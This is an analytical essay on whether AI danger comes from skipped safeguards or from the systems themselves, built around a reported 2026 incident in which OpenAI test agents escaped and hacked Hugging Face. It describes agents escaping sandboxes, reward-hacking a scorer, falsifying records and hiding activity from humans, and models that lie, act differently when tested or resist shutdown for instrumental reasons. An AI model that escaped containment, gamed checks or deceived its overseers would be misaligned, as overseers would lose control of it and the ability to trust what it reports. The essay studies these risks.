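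Developers who know how a system will misbehave can prevent that specific behaviour. If they expect trouble but don't know what form it will take, they need a barrier that works against many kinds of misbehaviour, such as keeping the system on computers with no connection to anything else. Such barriers tend to get in the way of useful work, so developers are always under pressure to relax them.

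A harm may be foreseeable even if nobody can prevent it without abandoning the activity. People easily confuse foreseeable harm with preventable harm because they usually call an accident foreseeable to complain that someone should have taken a precaution. After an accident in the summer of 2026, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that it was an "open secret" among developers that such an incident had long been expected and that the best scientists still didn't know how to prevent it.

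### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The known damage was limited, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Almost everyone who commented agreed on those facts, but they disagreed about the cause.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes missing precautions in its explanation of the incident. It says the agents were operating "under reduced safeguards" because the company wanted to see what they could do. OpenAI had not applied the protections that surround the models it sells, and it did not run its software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. When OpenAI later reran the same kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT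 users get, it found that the tendency to break into systems could fall more than a hundredfold. It also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

The company also had warnings. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in May an internal team had noticed agents going online without permission, and that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a later *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed senior executives months before the incident to say that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come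 out on time. If that is right, the safeguard was missing because somebody decided to do without it. Hart and Honoré's test would count that decision as a cause both because it was deliberate and because it departed from what people expect of a careful laboratory.

But OpenAI also blamed the training, which is harder to classify. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed parts of the system that were off limits, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. The agents had also learned not to give up easily, and OpenAI gave them problems that may have had no permitted solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during the incident came from those 198.

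Faulty training looks like a missing precaution if the developer knew how to train the system better, but it is a problem with this kind of system if nobody knows how. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible, which suggests it thinks better training is available. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, disagrees. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, he writes that better safeguards "will not be enough" as models improve, that developers must fix the training, and that "We do not know how to do that."

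Outside experts named other missing precautions. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI should already have had monitoring that looks at an agent's whole sequence of actions. Joshua Saxe, who co-founded a security start-up, thought the company should have isolated the test environment. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported more suggestions in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. A manager at a network security company wanted controls outside the model, and an executive who had worked on identity checks for air travellers wanted better online credentials. Hugging Face's chief executive, whose company hosts open models, said that defenders needed open models without restrictions. Several of these people named a safeguard close to their own line of work, though all of them may be right that their safeguard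 would have helped.

The experts also disagreed about the word "rogue", which matters because of Hart and Honoré's point about deliberate acts. If the agents rebelled, they look like the thief in Lord Hoffmann's example, and the missing safeguards look like the unattended car. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that there had been no rebellion: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant only that the agents had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended. Hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Hobbhahn has the stronger argument. A system can act without malice and still do something its makers would have forbidden, and their failure to prevent it doesn't mean they asked for it.

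The outside investigation further complicates Woodward's picture. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent research groups, spent six days examining the incident. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* explains that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the answers to their test. They were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check whether they had cheated. Some tried to falsify the records of what they had done. A few briefly considered telling a human, but none did. However, OpenAI quotes agents that recognised the activity as unethical and refused to join in. These refusals suggest that training had instilled some restraint that developers might strengthen, which is better news than if all the agents had tended to behave the same way.

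Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, thinks that securing test environments will not be enough. Cotra told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will try their hardest to find holes. Cotra still asks for precautions, namely minimum standards and a new science of training models that don't want to cheat. Since nobody has that science yet, this position is close to the view that the risk from today's most capable agents lies in the systems themselves, combined with hope that later ones can be made safer.

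Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, are closer to the precautions view. They say that known methods would have prevented the incident, and they agree with security specialists that OpenAI's protections were inadequate. But they deny that controlling agents is a solved problem, and they expect control to keep up only if companies invest in it. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

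### How supporters of a ban read the incident

People who want to prohibit superintelligence mostly treated the incident as a small example of a larger problem. Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) first criticized a missing precaution, since OpenAI hadn't noticed the incident for several days. It then said that AI systems must be guaranteed to stay under meaningful human control, which no company knows how to do. The institute's co-founder Max Tegmark called the incident a "canary in the coal mine" in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, because the companies intend to build systems far more capable than these agents. But Tegmark also compared AI to food and medicine, and said that regulation had dealt with thalidomide and "We can fix AI the same way." Like Stuart Russell's account of the Statement on Superintelligence, this comparison supports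 a conditional prohibition better than a permanent one.

*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models were too dangerous. Someone who thinks the risk lies in missing precautions would tell OpenAI to bring the team back. ControlAI's argument makes sense only with a further premise, perhaps that companies racing one another will keep dropping such precautions, or that the team could not have made a superintelligence safe anyway. The reported dismantling supports only the first of these, because it is evidence of what developers are likely to do and not of what is possible.

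Sceptics read the same facts as a reason for less alarm. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins says that the agents "were not properly restricted" and that commentators had uncritically accepted the industry's story about how powerful its products are. But agents can be both poorly restricted and powerful, and the danger of restricting them poorly depends on what they can do.

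Kahn and Forlini report that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, first responded to the incident by calling for mandatory independent testing, disclosure of incidents and international cooperation. By September, he and Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill that cites the incident and would ban superintelligence.

### What further fact would decide

The incident alone cannot show whether good safeguards are enough, because OpenAI had not put its good safeguards in place. A crash in which nobody wore a seat belt is a good argument for seat belts, but it is weak evidence about how many people would die in faster cars with their belts on. To choose between the two readings, people need to know how much risk remains with the best safeguards in place, both for these agents and for the more capable ones that follow.

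OpenAI's tests after the incident are a start, and they favour the precautions view for the July agents, but they have two weaknesses. First, OpenAI says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this sort of behaviour, so the monitoring may look more reliable than it would have been against something new. Second, a hundredfold drop in attempted break-ins may still leave too many. If, hypothetically, one run in ten led to an attempt, 10,000 runs would produce 1,000 attempts without the protections and 10 with them. Whether ten is acceptable depends on what the other safeguards catch and what an agent could do if it got through.

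The record is also incomplete. OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). By OpenAI's own account, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July, when a security alert led to their discovery. If a fuller investigation found that agents had kept hidden access after the clean-up, that would be strong evidence against relying on containment. OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control access to it, as Fortune (2026) noted in an earlier article. A model that nobody could find or switch off would be a much harder problem. The researchers also relied on AI agents, including a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the enormous record. They said they couldn't rule out that this model had misled them.

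The most informative event would be an escape from a laboratory that had all its safeguards running. Anthropic's incidents don't qualify, because a basic precaution had already failed. The Office of Rep. Lieu describes three cases since April in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies after a vendor mistakenly gave the models internet access. In September, Ruiz reported in *Did OpenAI lose control?* that OpenAI had paused training a second time, after agents escaped a test environment and probed government websites. If those agents got past the protections that OpenAI announced in August, that gives a good deal of support to the view that the risk lies in the systems themselves. But OpenAI also said in August that some of its research did not yet meet the new requirements, and if the agents came from that research, a precaution was again missing.

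## The case that the risk lies in missing precautions

Engineers and regulators have made many dangerous machines safe enough for everyday use, and people who hold the precautions view expect them to do the same with AI. Their argument has five premises:

1. Other dangerous technologies became acceptably safe through engineering and regulation.
2. The harms that AI has done so far trace to identifiable omissions.
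3. Future harms are foreseeable enough for people to guard against them.
4. Adequate precautions exist, or people can find them in time.
5. Developers will adopt those precautions if governments require them.

On this view, AI is dangerous because people leave out precautions they could take, so governments should require those precautions and allow the technology.

The case depends mostly on the claim that adequate precautions exist. If they do, and today's risk is too high, then the risk lies in missing precautions, whatever happened in other industries. The history of other technologies and the record of AI accidents are reasons to believe that claim. Whether developers would obey a law affects only whether regulation would work.

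### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University gave the best-known version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because businesses had to invent uses for them and reorganise their work. They expect AI to cause accidents and worsen inequality, but they think people can deal with these problems in familiar ways.

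Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps. A very capable AI system first gains power over the world, then uses that power against people's interests. Researchers who expect superintelligence tend to assume that it will gain power, so they concentrate on aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from doing so, and they give alignment only a limited role.

Most of the tools Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from existing engineering. Under the rule of *least privilege*, an AI agent can reach only what its task requires, so an agent that books travel cannot open payroll records. A *circuit breaker* halts the system when it crosses a set limit, such as an unusual number of payments in an hour. Developers can also make an agent's actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable AI system supervise a more capable one. They don't want a person to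 approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without reading it, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

This approach works only if people can keep up with the systems they supervise. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can, because people will have AI to help them. They predicted that AI would far outperform people, as it does in chess, in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Their prediction looks less likely than it did in 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. In 30 hours, the model also put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A supervisor who cannot follow an agent's work can still limit what the agent can access, but will find it harder to notice anything harmful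 in the work.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project rejects the ideas that control is enough without alignment and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. The two disagreements are connected. If no AI system will ever be much more capable than people using AI, permissions and circuit breakers may well be enough. They are far less reassuring against a system that can find holes its supervisors don't know about.

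### Safety as a property of the whole organisation

Another version comes from *system safety*, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole organisation and its surroundings rather than of any one part. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors already knew that the seals could fail this way, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the organisation had gradually come to treat the warning signs as normal. A better seal would have saved that flight, but NASA would have continued to overlook warnings.

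Kroll and colleagues think AI developers are repeating the mistake. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, test it on benchmarks and put filters around it, all of which improve a component. Kroll and colleagues would add senior safety staff, rewards for people who habitually look for problems, and honest inquiries after near misses. They believe such measures can make AI safer but can never "solve" safety. That is enough for the precautions view, which requires only that the risk be acceptable.

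They only partly support that view, though. They say that attributing accidents to a failure to take necessary precautions "oversimplifies safety", because many accidents happen when everything works as its designers intended. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since giving a junior engineer the authority to stop a launch is also a precaution. Their warning applies to anyone who expects to trace each accident to a single missing part.

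*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) draws on studies of "high-reliability organisations", such as those that run aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants. Researchers began these studies partly in response to Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that complex, tightly linked systems will eventually fail whatever their safeguards. The organisations they studied take a long period without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They employ people with different kinds of training to question the accepted explanation of an event, and anyone can halt operations. OpenAI's staff did nearly the opposite in June 2026, when they received a security alert and let the test continue.

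Dietterich also concluded that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 wanted people, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, so more than nine alarms in ten were wrong. A police force can have people check each alarm, but an officer whose body camera raises one during a confrontation with someone who may be armed has no time to check. Someone who holds the precautions view can therefore support a ban limited to settings where the precautions won't work.

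### Aviation and other precedents

Aviation is probably the best precedent. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide had a one in 350,000 chance of being killed per boarding between 1968 and 1977, and a one in 13.7 million chance between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, halving roughly every nine years, while airlines carried far more people.

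Much of this came from studying crashes. Kroll and colleagues quote a saying from aviation that "checklists are written in blood". The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows why even capable engineers who were trying hard to prevent crashes often learned what to fix only after people had died. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean. Engineers grounded the fleet, considered what might have gone wrong, made dozens of modifications and returned the aircraft to service in March. A second Comet broke up two weeks later. Only then did investigators repeatedly pressurise a fuselage in a water tank and find that the metal cracked from fatigue, a problem the modifications had not fixed.

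The two Comet crashes killed 56 people, and everyone else was able to learn from them. The main objection to using aviation as a model for superintelligence is that the first serious failure of a superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving nobody to investigate it. If so, its engineers would have to prevent that first failure, which the Comet's engineers did not do.

Supporters of the precautions view can reply that people also learn from accidents that kill nobody. OpenAI learned a good deal about monitoring and training from the Hugging Face incident, which did little harm to anyone outside the two companies. This reply is fair if weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, but it doesn't cover a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough for misbehavior to succeed, because such a system would provide no near misses to study.

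The other precedents are more mixed. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, lists railways, cars, nuclear energy and genetic engineering among the technologies that societies have learned to regulate. But Kaplan also notes that road accidents kill more than a million people a year. People accept that toll because they value driving, so cars became acceptable without becoming very safe. Nobody has accepted a comparable trade-off over human extinction. A list of successfully regulated technologies also leaves out those like asbestos and leaded petrol, which many countries banned after deciding that careful use was not enough.

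*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, because one would expect a slow start both from a technology like electricity and from one that later escapes human control. The precedents are good evidence about AI systems whose failures people can survive and investigate, but weak evidence about other AI systems.

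### The record of AI accidents

Recent accidents have mostly involved missing precautions. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a test of hacking ability, though this was not part of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its riskiest tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it was able to resume most of its testing by October, after it had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. It could have taken all of these measures before the accident.

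After almost any accident, however, investigators can name something that would have prevented it. The record supports the precautions view only if people could have identified the omission beforehand, and in some cases that is doubtful. Kroll and colleagues describe software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated how ill people were from the cost of their treatment. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its developers had worried about bias and hadn't switched off any safeguard, but they didn't see that cost was a poor measure of illness.

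Kaplan presents the Hugging Face incident as a clear case of missing precautions, in which an AI with its safeguards disabled finished its assigned task and "dutifully reported its results". Kaplan wrote this the day after the news broke, before the outside investigation found that some of the agents had tried to falsify their records. The missing safeguards are a much better explanation of how the agents got out than of why they behaved this way afterward.

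The AI systems that have caused accidents so far were ones that people could stop afterwards, so the accident record is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

### Guarding against harms that nobody has foreseen

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think people can reliably foresee the effects of AI, so in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they recommend adapting to the effects as they appear. Their main policy is *resilience*, which means making society better at withstanding harm and recovering from it, wherever the harm comes from.

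A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user plans to sell shoes or steal passwords, so training a model to refuse fraudulent ones would either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training stop the fraud after the message is written, whether by a person or a machine. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan make the same argument about biological attacks. An attacker needs materials and equipment as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances.

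This suggests a better version of the premise about foreseeable harm. Defenders need to know what an AI system would have to do to cause serious harm, such as breaking into a power grid or buying a pathogen, and then make those actions difficult. They needn't predict what goals the system will have or how it will reason, which would be much harder. This still assumes that defenders can list the routes to serious harm, and they may not be able to if the system is better than they are at finding them.

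Recovery is also impossible if a catastrophe kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out the danger. They contrast such risks with nuclear war, where nobody expects further observation to settle the matter.

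The distinction is real, but it doesn't show that a speculative risk deserves less precaution. If the asteroid's chance of hitting had still been 2% a month before the date, people near the likely point of impact would have had good reason to leave. The astronomers also knew which measurements would show whether it would hit, and had years to make them. AI researchers have no agreed measurement of this kind and don't know how long they have.

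Narayanan and Kapoor's more direct reason for doubting the catastrophe is that an AI system has to prove itself in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them "as quickly as possible" would never be put in charge of a factory. This is a good argument against fears of a clumsy system that takes orders too literally, but a poor one against fears of a system that behaves well whenever people are watching, since that system would pass every trial. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and note that defenders have an advantage because they can look inside the system. That advantage is modest for now, because nobody understands much of what they find there.

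### How well current precautions work

The most useful evidence compares the same or similar AI systems with and without some precaution. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model released under two names. Anthropic judged that criminals could do serious damage with the model's hacking skills, so it gave the general public Fable 5, which passes requests on some topics to a weaker model. These safeguards are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some with harmless requests. Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. If the safeguards work as Anthropic intends, this is what the precautions view predicts, since the dangerous ability still exists and most customers hardly notice the protection.

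Precautions can also change how a model tends to behave. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model was less likely to leave a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, in controlled tests. According to Help Net Security, in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside in 39% of test scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, scored 3.3%, which suggests that the improvement was not a fluke of one training run.

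A twelvefold improvement in about five months is impressive, and much faster than anything in aviation. But 3.1% is still a lot if agents get many opportunities. Suppose that an agent met 100 such openings and took each with a probability of 3.1%, independently of the others. The chance that it would take at least one is

1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96,

or 96%. Real sandboxes should offer far fewer openings than one that Anthropic had weakened, so this is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 escapes. It shows that a low rate per opportunity is reassuring only if the opportunities are rare too.

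An AI model can improve in one kind of behaviour while getting worse in another. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, when monitoring Mythos 5.1, it had found one class of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, and no sign of long-term deception. In taking those actions, the model had apparently been trying to finish users' tasks rather than pursue a goal of its own. But Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more willing to lie when instructed to. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach.

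The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. They may behave better for that reason, which is a further reason to doubt all such results.

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, judged that people still have work to do in preparing for catastrophic risks but are on track. That judgment is defensible for current models, because developers have made large and repeated improvements, and several of the worst failures happened where they had not applied measures they already had. None of the figures concerns a superintelligence, because none exists to test. Whether adequate precautions can be found "in time" depends on how soon someone builds one, and the same companies are working on both superintelligence and the precautions.

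### Whether competing developers would take precautions

A developer that spends six months on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an old problem with a known solution. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, because workers and customers suffered most of the harm. This ended when regulation made the companies bear the consequences of their own carelessness, through inspections, liability or compulsory labels.

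Narayanan and Kapoor also think the market sometimes rewards caution. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was reportedly the most careful and became the most successful. Cruise moved faster, had worse safety results and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the companies' safety records helped cause these outcomes, though that is a lot to infer from a handful of companies.

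Social media companies, by contrast, competed to make their feeds more absorbing, and regulators were slow to act. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the main difference is that everyone can see who caused a car crash, whereas researchers still argue about what social media does to people. Some harms from AI will be as easy to attribute as car crashes. But an AI agent that breaks into a company and falsifies its records is closer to social media, because the victim may not learn whose agent it was, or even that an agent was involved.

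Governments also compete, and a country might relax its rules to help its own developers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who leave military AI out of their analysis, see little reason to expect this, since careless use of AI mostly hurts the country that allows it. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never set off a race to build unsafe reactors. The comparison suits a badly run hospital system or a faulty delivery robot, but not agents that can reach any computer on the internet. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked another company without physically leaving their own test. A government that allowed a dangerous superintelligence would risk everyone's lives, not only its citizens'.

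By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were less confident in governments. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they concede that the US government has a poor record of providing them. They still prefer resilience to restricting which models companies may release, because the techniques for building AI are widely known and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. This argument also counts against relying on safeguards at the laboratory, since the same facts make precautions harder to enforce on developers. A law in one country can require monitoring and filters, but a user elsewhere can run a downloaded model without either.

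Kroll and colleagues add that organisations under pressure often comply for show, carrying out the audit and completing the documents without anyone checking whether the risk has fallen. The fifth premise is probably true of precautions that an inspector can verify, such as keeping a test environment off the internet. It is much less certain for precautions such as careful training, where even the developer may not know whether it has done enough.

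### A climb to Armageddon

The argument so far rests on the assumption that preventing accidents reduces harm. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that preventing AI accidents may increase harm.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first. If she falls now she may break some bones, and if she falls later she may die, so the bystander should refuse. Their argument about AI has the same form:

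- *Certain failure.* A serious AI failure will happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- *Getting worse.* The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the results to be.
- *Comparison.* People should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if they add safety measures than if they don't.
- *Common decency.* People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

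It follows that people should not add safety measures to AI. Cappelen and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to safety measures in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not help it develop into a more dangerous one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the power of AI doubles every year and that the deaths its first failure would cause double too. The failure would kill 20,000 people in year 1, 40,000 in year 2, 160,000 in year 4 and 320,000 in year 5. Without a safety measure, it is equally likely to come in year 1 or year 2. The measure delays it by three years, to year 4 or year 5.

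| Assumptions | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| No safety measure | 30,000 |
| The measure only delays the failure | 240,000 |
| It delays the failure and prevents half the deaths | 120,000 |
| It delays the failure and prevents 90% of the deaths | 24,000 |
| It has a 90% chance of preventing the failure for good, and otherwise delays it | 24,000 |

With these numbers, the measure has to prevent more than 87.5% of the expected deaths to be worthwhile. This threshold depends heavily on how quickly the danger grows. If deaths rose by 10% a year, a three-year delay would increase them by only about a third, and the measure would be worthwhile if it prevented a quarter of them.

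Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. One, *Optimism*, holds that failure isn't certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. They doubt this because every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people and devices. They also think precision is harder than destruction, just as hitting a bullseye takes more skill than damaging the wall around the dartboard. Using AI to improve safety doesn't reassure them, because its power to protect and its power to harm would fluctuate. Even if its power to protect were usually greater, one lapse would be enough for a disaster, and a later lapse would be worse.

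The case for certain failure is weaker than it looks, because fallible safety measures don't make failure inevitable. If the chance of failure stayed at 5% a year, there would be a 92% chance of at least one failure within 50 years. But if it began at 5% and halved every year, the chance of a failure ever happening would be just under 10%. Aviation relied on many fallible people and still cut its risk by a factor of about 39. But it never had to halve its risk every year, or prevent a single crash that could kill everyone. The optimist's case therefore depends on risk falling much faster than in any precedent, and a few months of encouraging test results are too little to show that the improvement will last.

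*Mitigation* accepts that AI will fail and tries to limit the damage. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor propose is largely mitigation. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it, and that nobody can undo a death. They add that measures meant to limit the damage from a failure may also delay it, which brings back the original problem. But they concede that some measures work well both to prevent failures and to limit the damage. Handles fixed to a rock face would make a climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did, so she might be better off with them even though she would climb higher. Least privilege seems to work the same way, because an agent with few permissions has fewer ways to cause an accident and can do less damage when one happens.

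*Holism* also covers what happens after the first failure. In one form, people learn from a serious accident and prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if safety measures make each climb worse, they make a series of climbs worse too. This overlooks that a later climb may be different because people learned from an earlier fall, as later airliners were because of the Comet. Still, this point about learning helps the precautions view less than it might seem to, because if people can learn as much from a small accident as from a large one, they have a reason to let the small one happen early.

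In another form of Holism, the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues call this a gamble, because an AI system able to cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. In the last form, catastrophe is coming regardless, so people should still prevent smaller disasters on the way. For example, if a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and the authorities can prevent only the attack on the village, saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack bigger. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the terrorist, but reply that nobody can be sure of an AI catastrophe, since a superintelligence might simply ignore people, and that making AI look safe could attract money and bring the catastrophe forward. The example still damages their argument, because it shows that a worse first failure doesn't always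 mean a worse world.

Their comparison premise has some support in how companies behave. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards against misuse are what "allows us to make it available to all users", and sales to those users help pay for the next model. It is hard to say how much difference this makes, because Anthropic built the model before deciding who could use it, and a company without good safeguards might release its model anyway.

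The bystander could also persuade the climber to come down, rather than give her chalk or refuse it. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. A limit on how capable an AI system may become is also a precaution, but the argument doesn't count against it, because the limit keeps AI from becoming more powerful before it fails. Their objection applies to safety measures that allow AI to keep becoming more powerful.

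## The case that no available precaution would be enough

Supporters of the systems view have to show that even the best available precautions would leave too much risk. They have three largely unrelated main arguments. The best known concerns the goals a superintelligence might have. The second uses a theorem about what computer programs can determine about one another. The third draws on the study of industrial accidents and would apply even to AI systems without goals.

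### Goals and power

Most campaigners for a ban rely on an argument with four premises:

1. An AI system could combine great intelligence with almost any goal.
2. Power helps with almost any goal, and a shutdown gets in the way.
3. Training does not reliably give a system the goal that its developers intended.
4. If a superintelligence has the wrong goal, people will not get a chance to correct it.

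If all four claims are true, a superintelligence built by today's methods could easily have a goal that nobody chose, a reason to take control from people, and the ability to keep it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the first premise the *orthogonality thesis*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which a system could use to count the grains of sand on a beach as easily as to cure a disease. He uses a character invented by Derek Parfit to answer the objection that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless. The character cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, and an AI system could be just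 as skilled at pursuing an equally strange goal.

The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely bad goals are. If almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, a superintelligence could have the goal of looking after people. Bostrom warns that giving it such a goal might be hard in practice, but anyone who uses the first premise has already accepted that a superintelligence with good goals is possible.

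Bostrom calls the second premise *instrumental convergence*. An agent with a goal for the future has a reason to keep existing so that it can work on that goal. It also has a reason to keep the goal, because a later version of itself with a different goal would stop pursuing the present one. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had described such tendencies as drives that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open the possibility that a precaution could counteract them. Bostrom thinks "drive" is a misleading word, because the agent needn't feel any urge, just as people file tax returns to avoid trouble without having a drive to do it.

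*The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because that helps it win and changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them. MIRI expects something similar from any AI system that can finish long tasks in the real world, because such tasks keep running into obstacles. The tendency to get round obstacles makes the system useful, but a person trying to switch it off is also an obstacle. OpenAI's agents, which had learned not to give up easily before they broke into Hugging Face, are a small example of a useful habit causing trouble.

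MIRI supports the third premise by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and it produced people who like sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Training likewise rewards behaviour, and a system may acquire a goal its developers did not intend because that goal happened to produce the right behaviour in training. Developers also cannot simply remove the dangerous part, because the planning ability that would make a superintelligence dangerous would also make it work.

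Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, describes how things can go wrong even when a system follows its instructions. Developers give the system a main goal and a set of safety limits written in ordinary language. The problem arises when it can't easily achieve the goal within those limits. It then has to search for a way to do both, and the search will tend to turn up interpretations that satisfy the wording of the limits but defeat their purpose. Corporate lawyers do this with tax law, and legislators then close the loopholes. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do the same with a superintelligence.

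The fourth premise distinguishes the argument from ordinary worries about faulty machines. Engineers usually learn from failures, as they did with the Comet airliner. MIRI replies that a system too weak to take over is in a fundamentally different situation from one that could. If a system were deceptively aligned, people could learn little from its good behaviour while it was too weak to take over. Developers could bury a system underground with no network connection, but MIRI points out that it would then be useless.

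### "Anything remotely like current techniques"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, made this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's thesis is narrower than its title. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI (quoted in full in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

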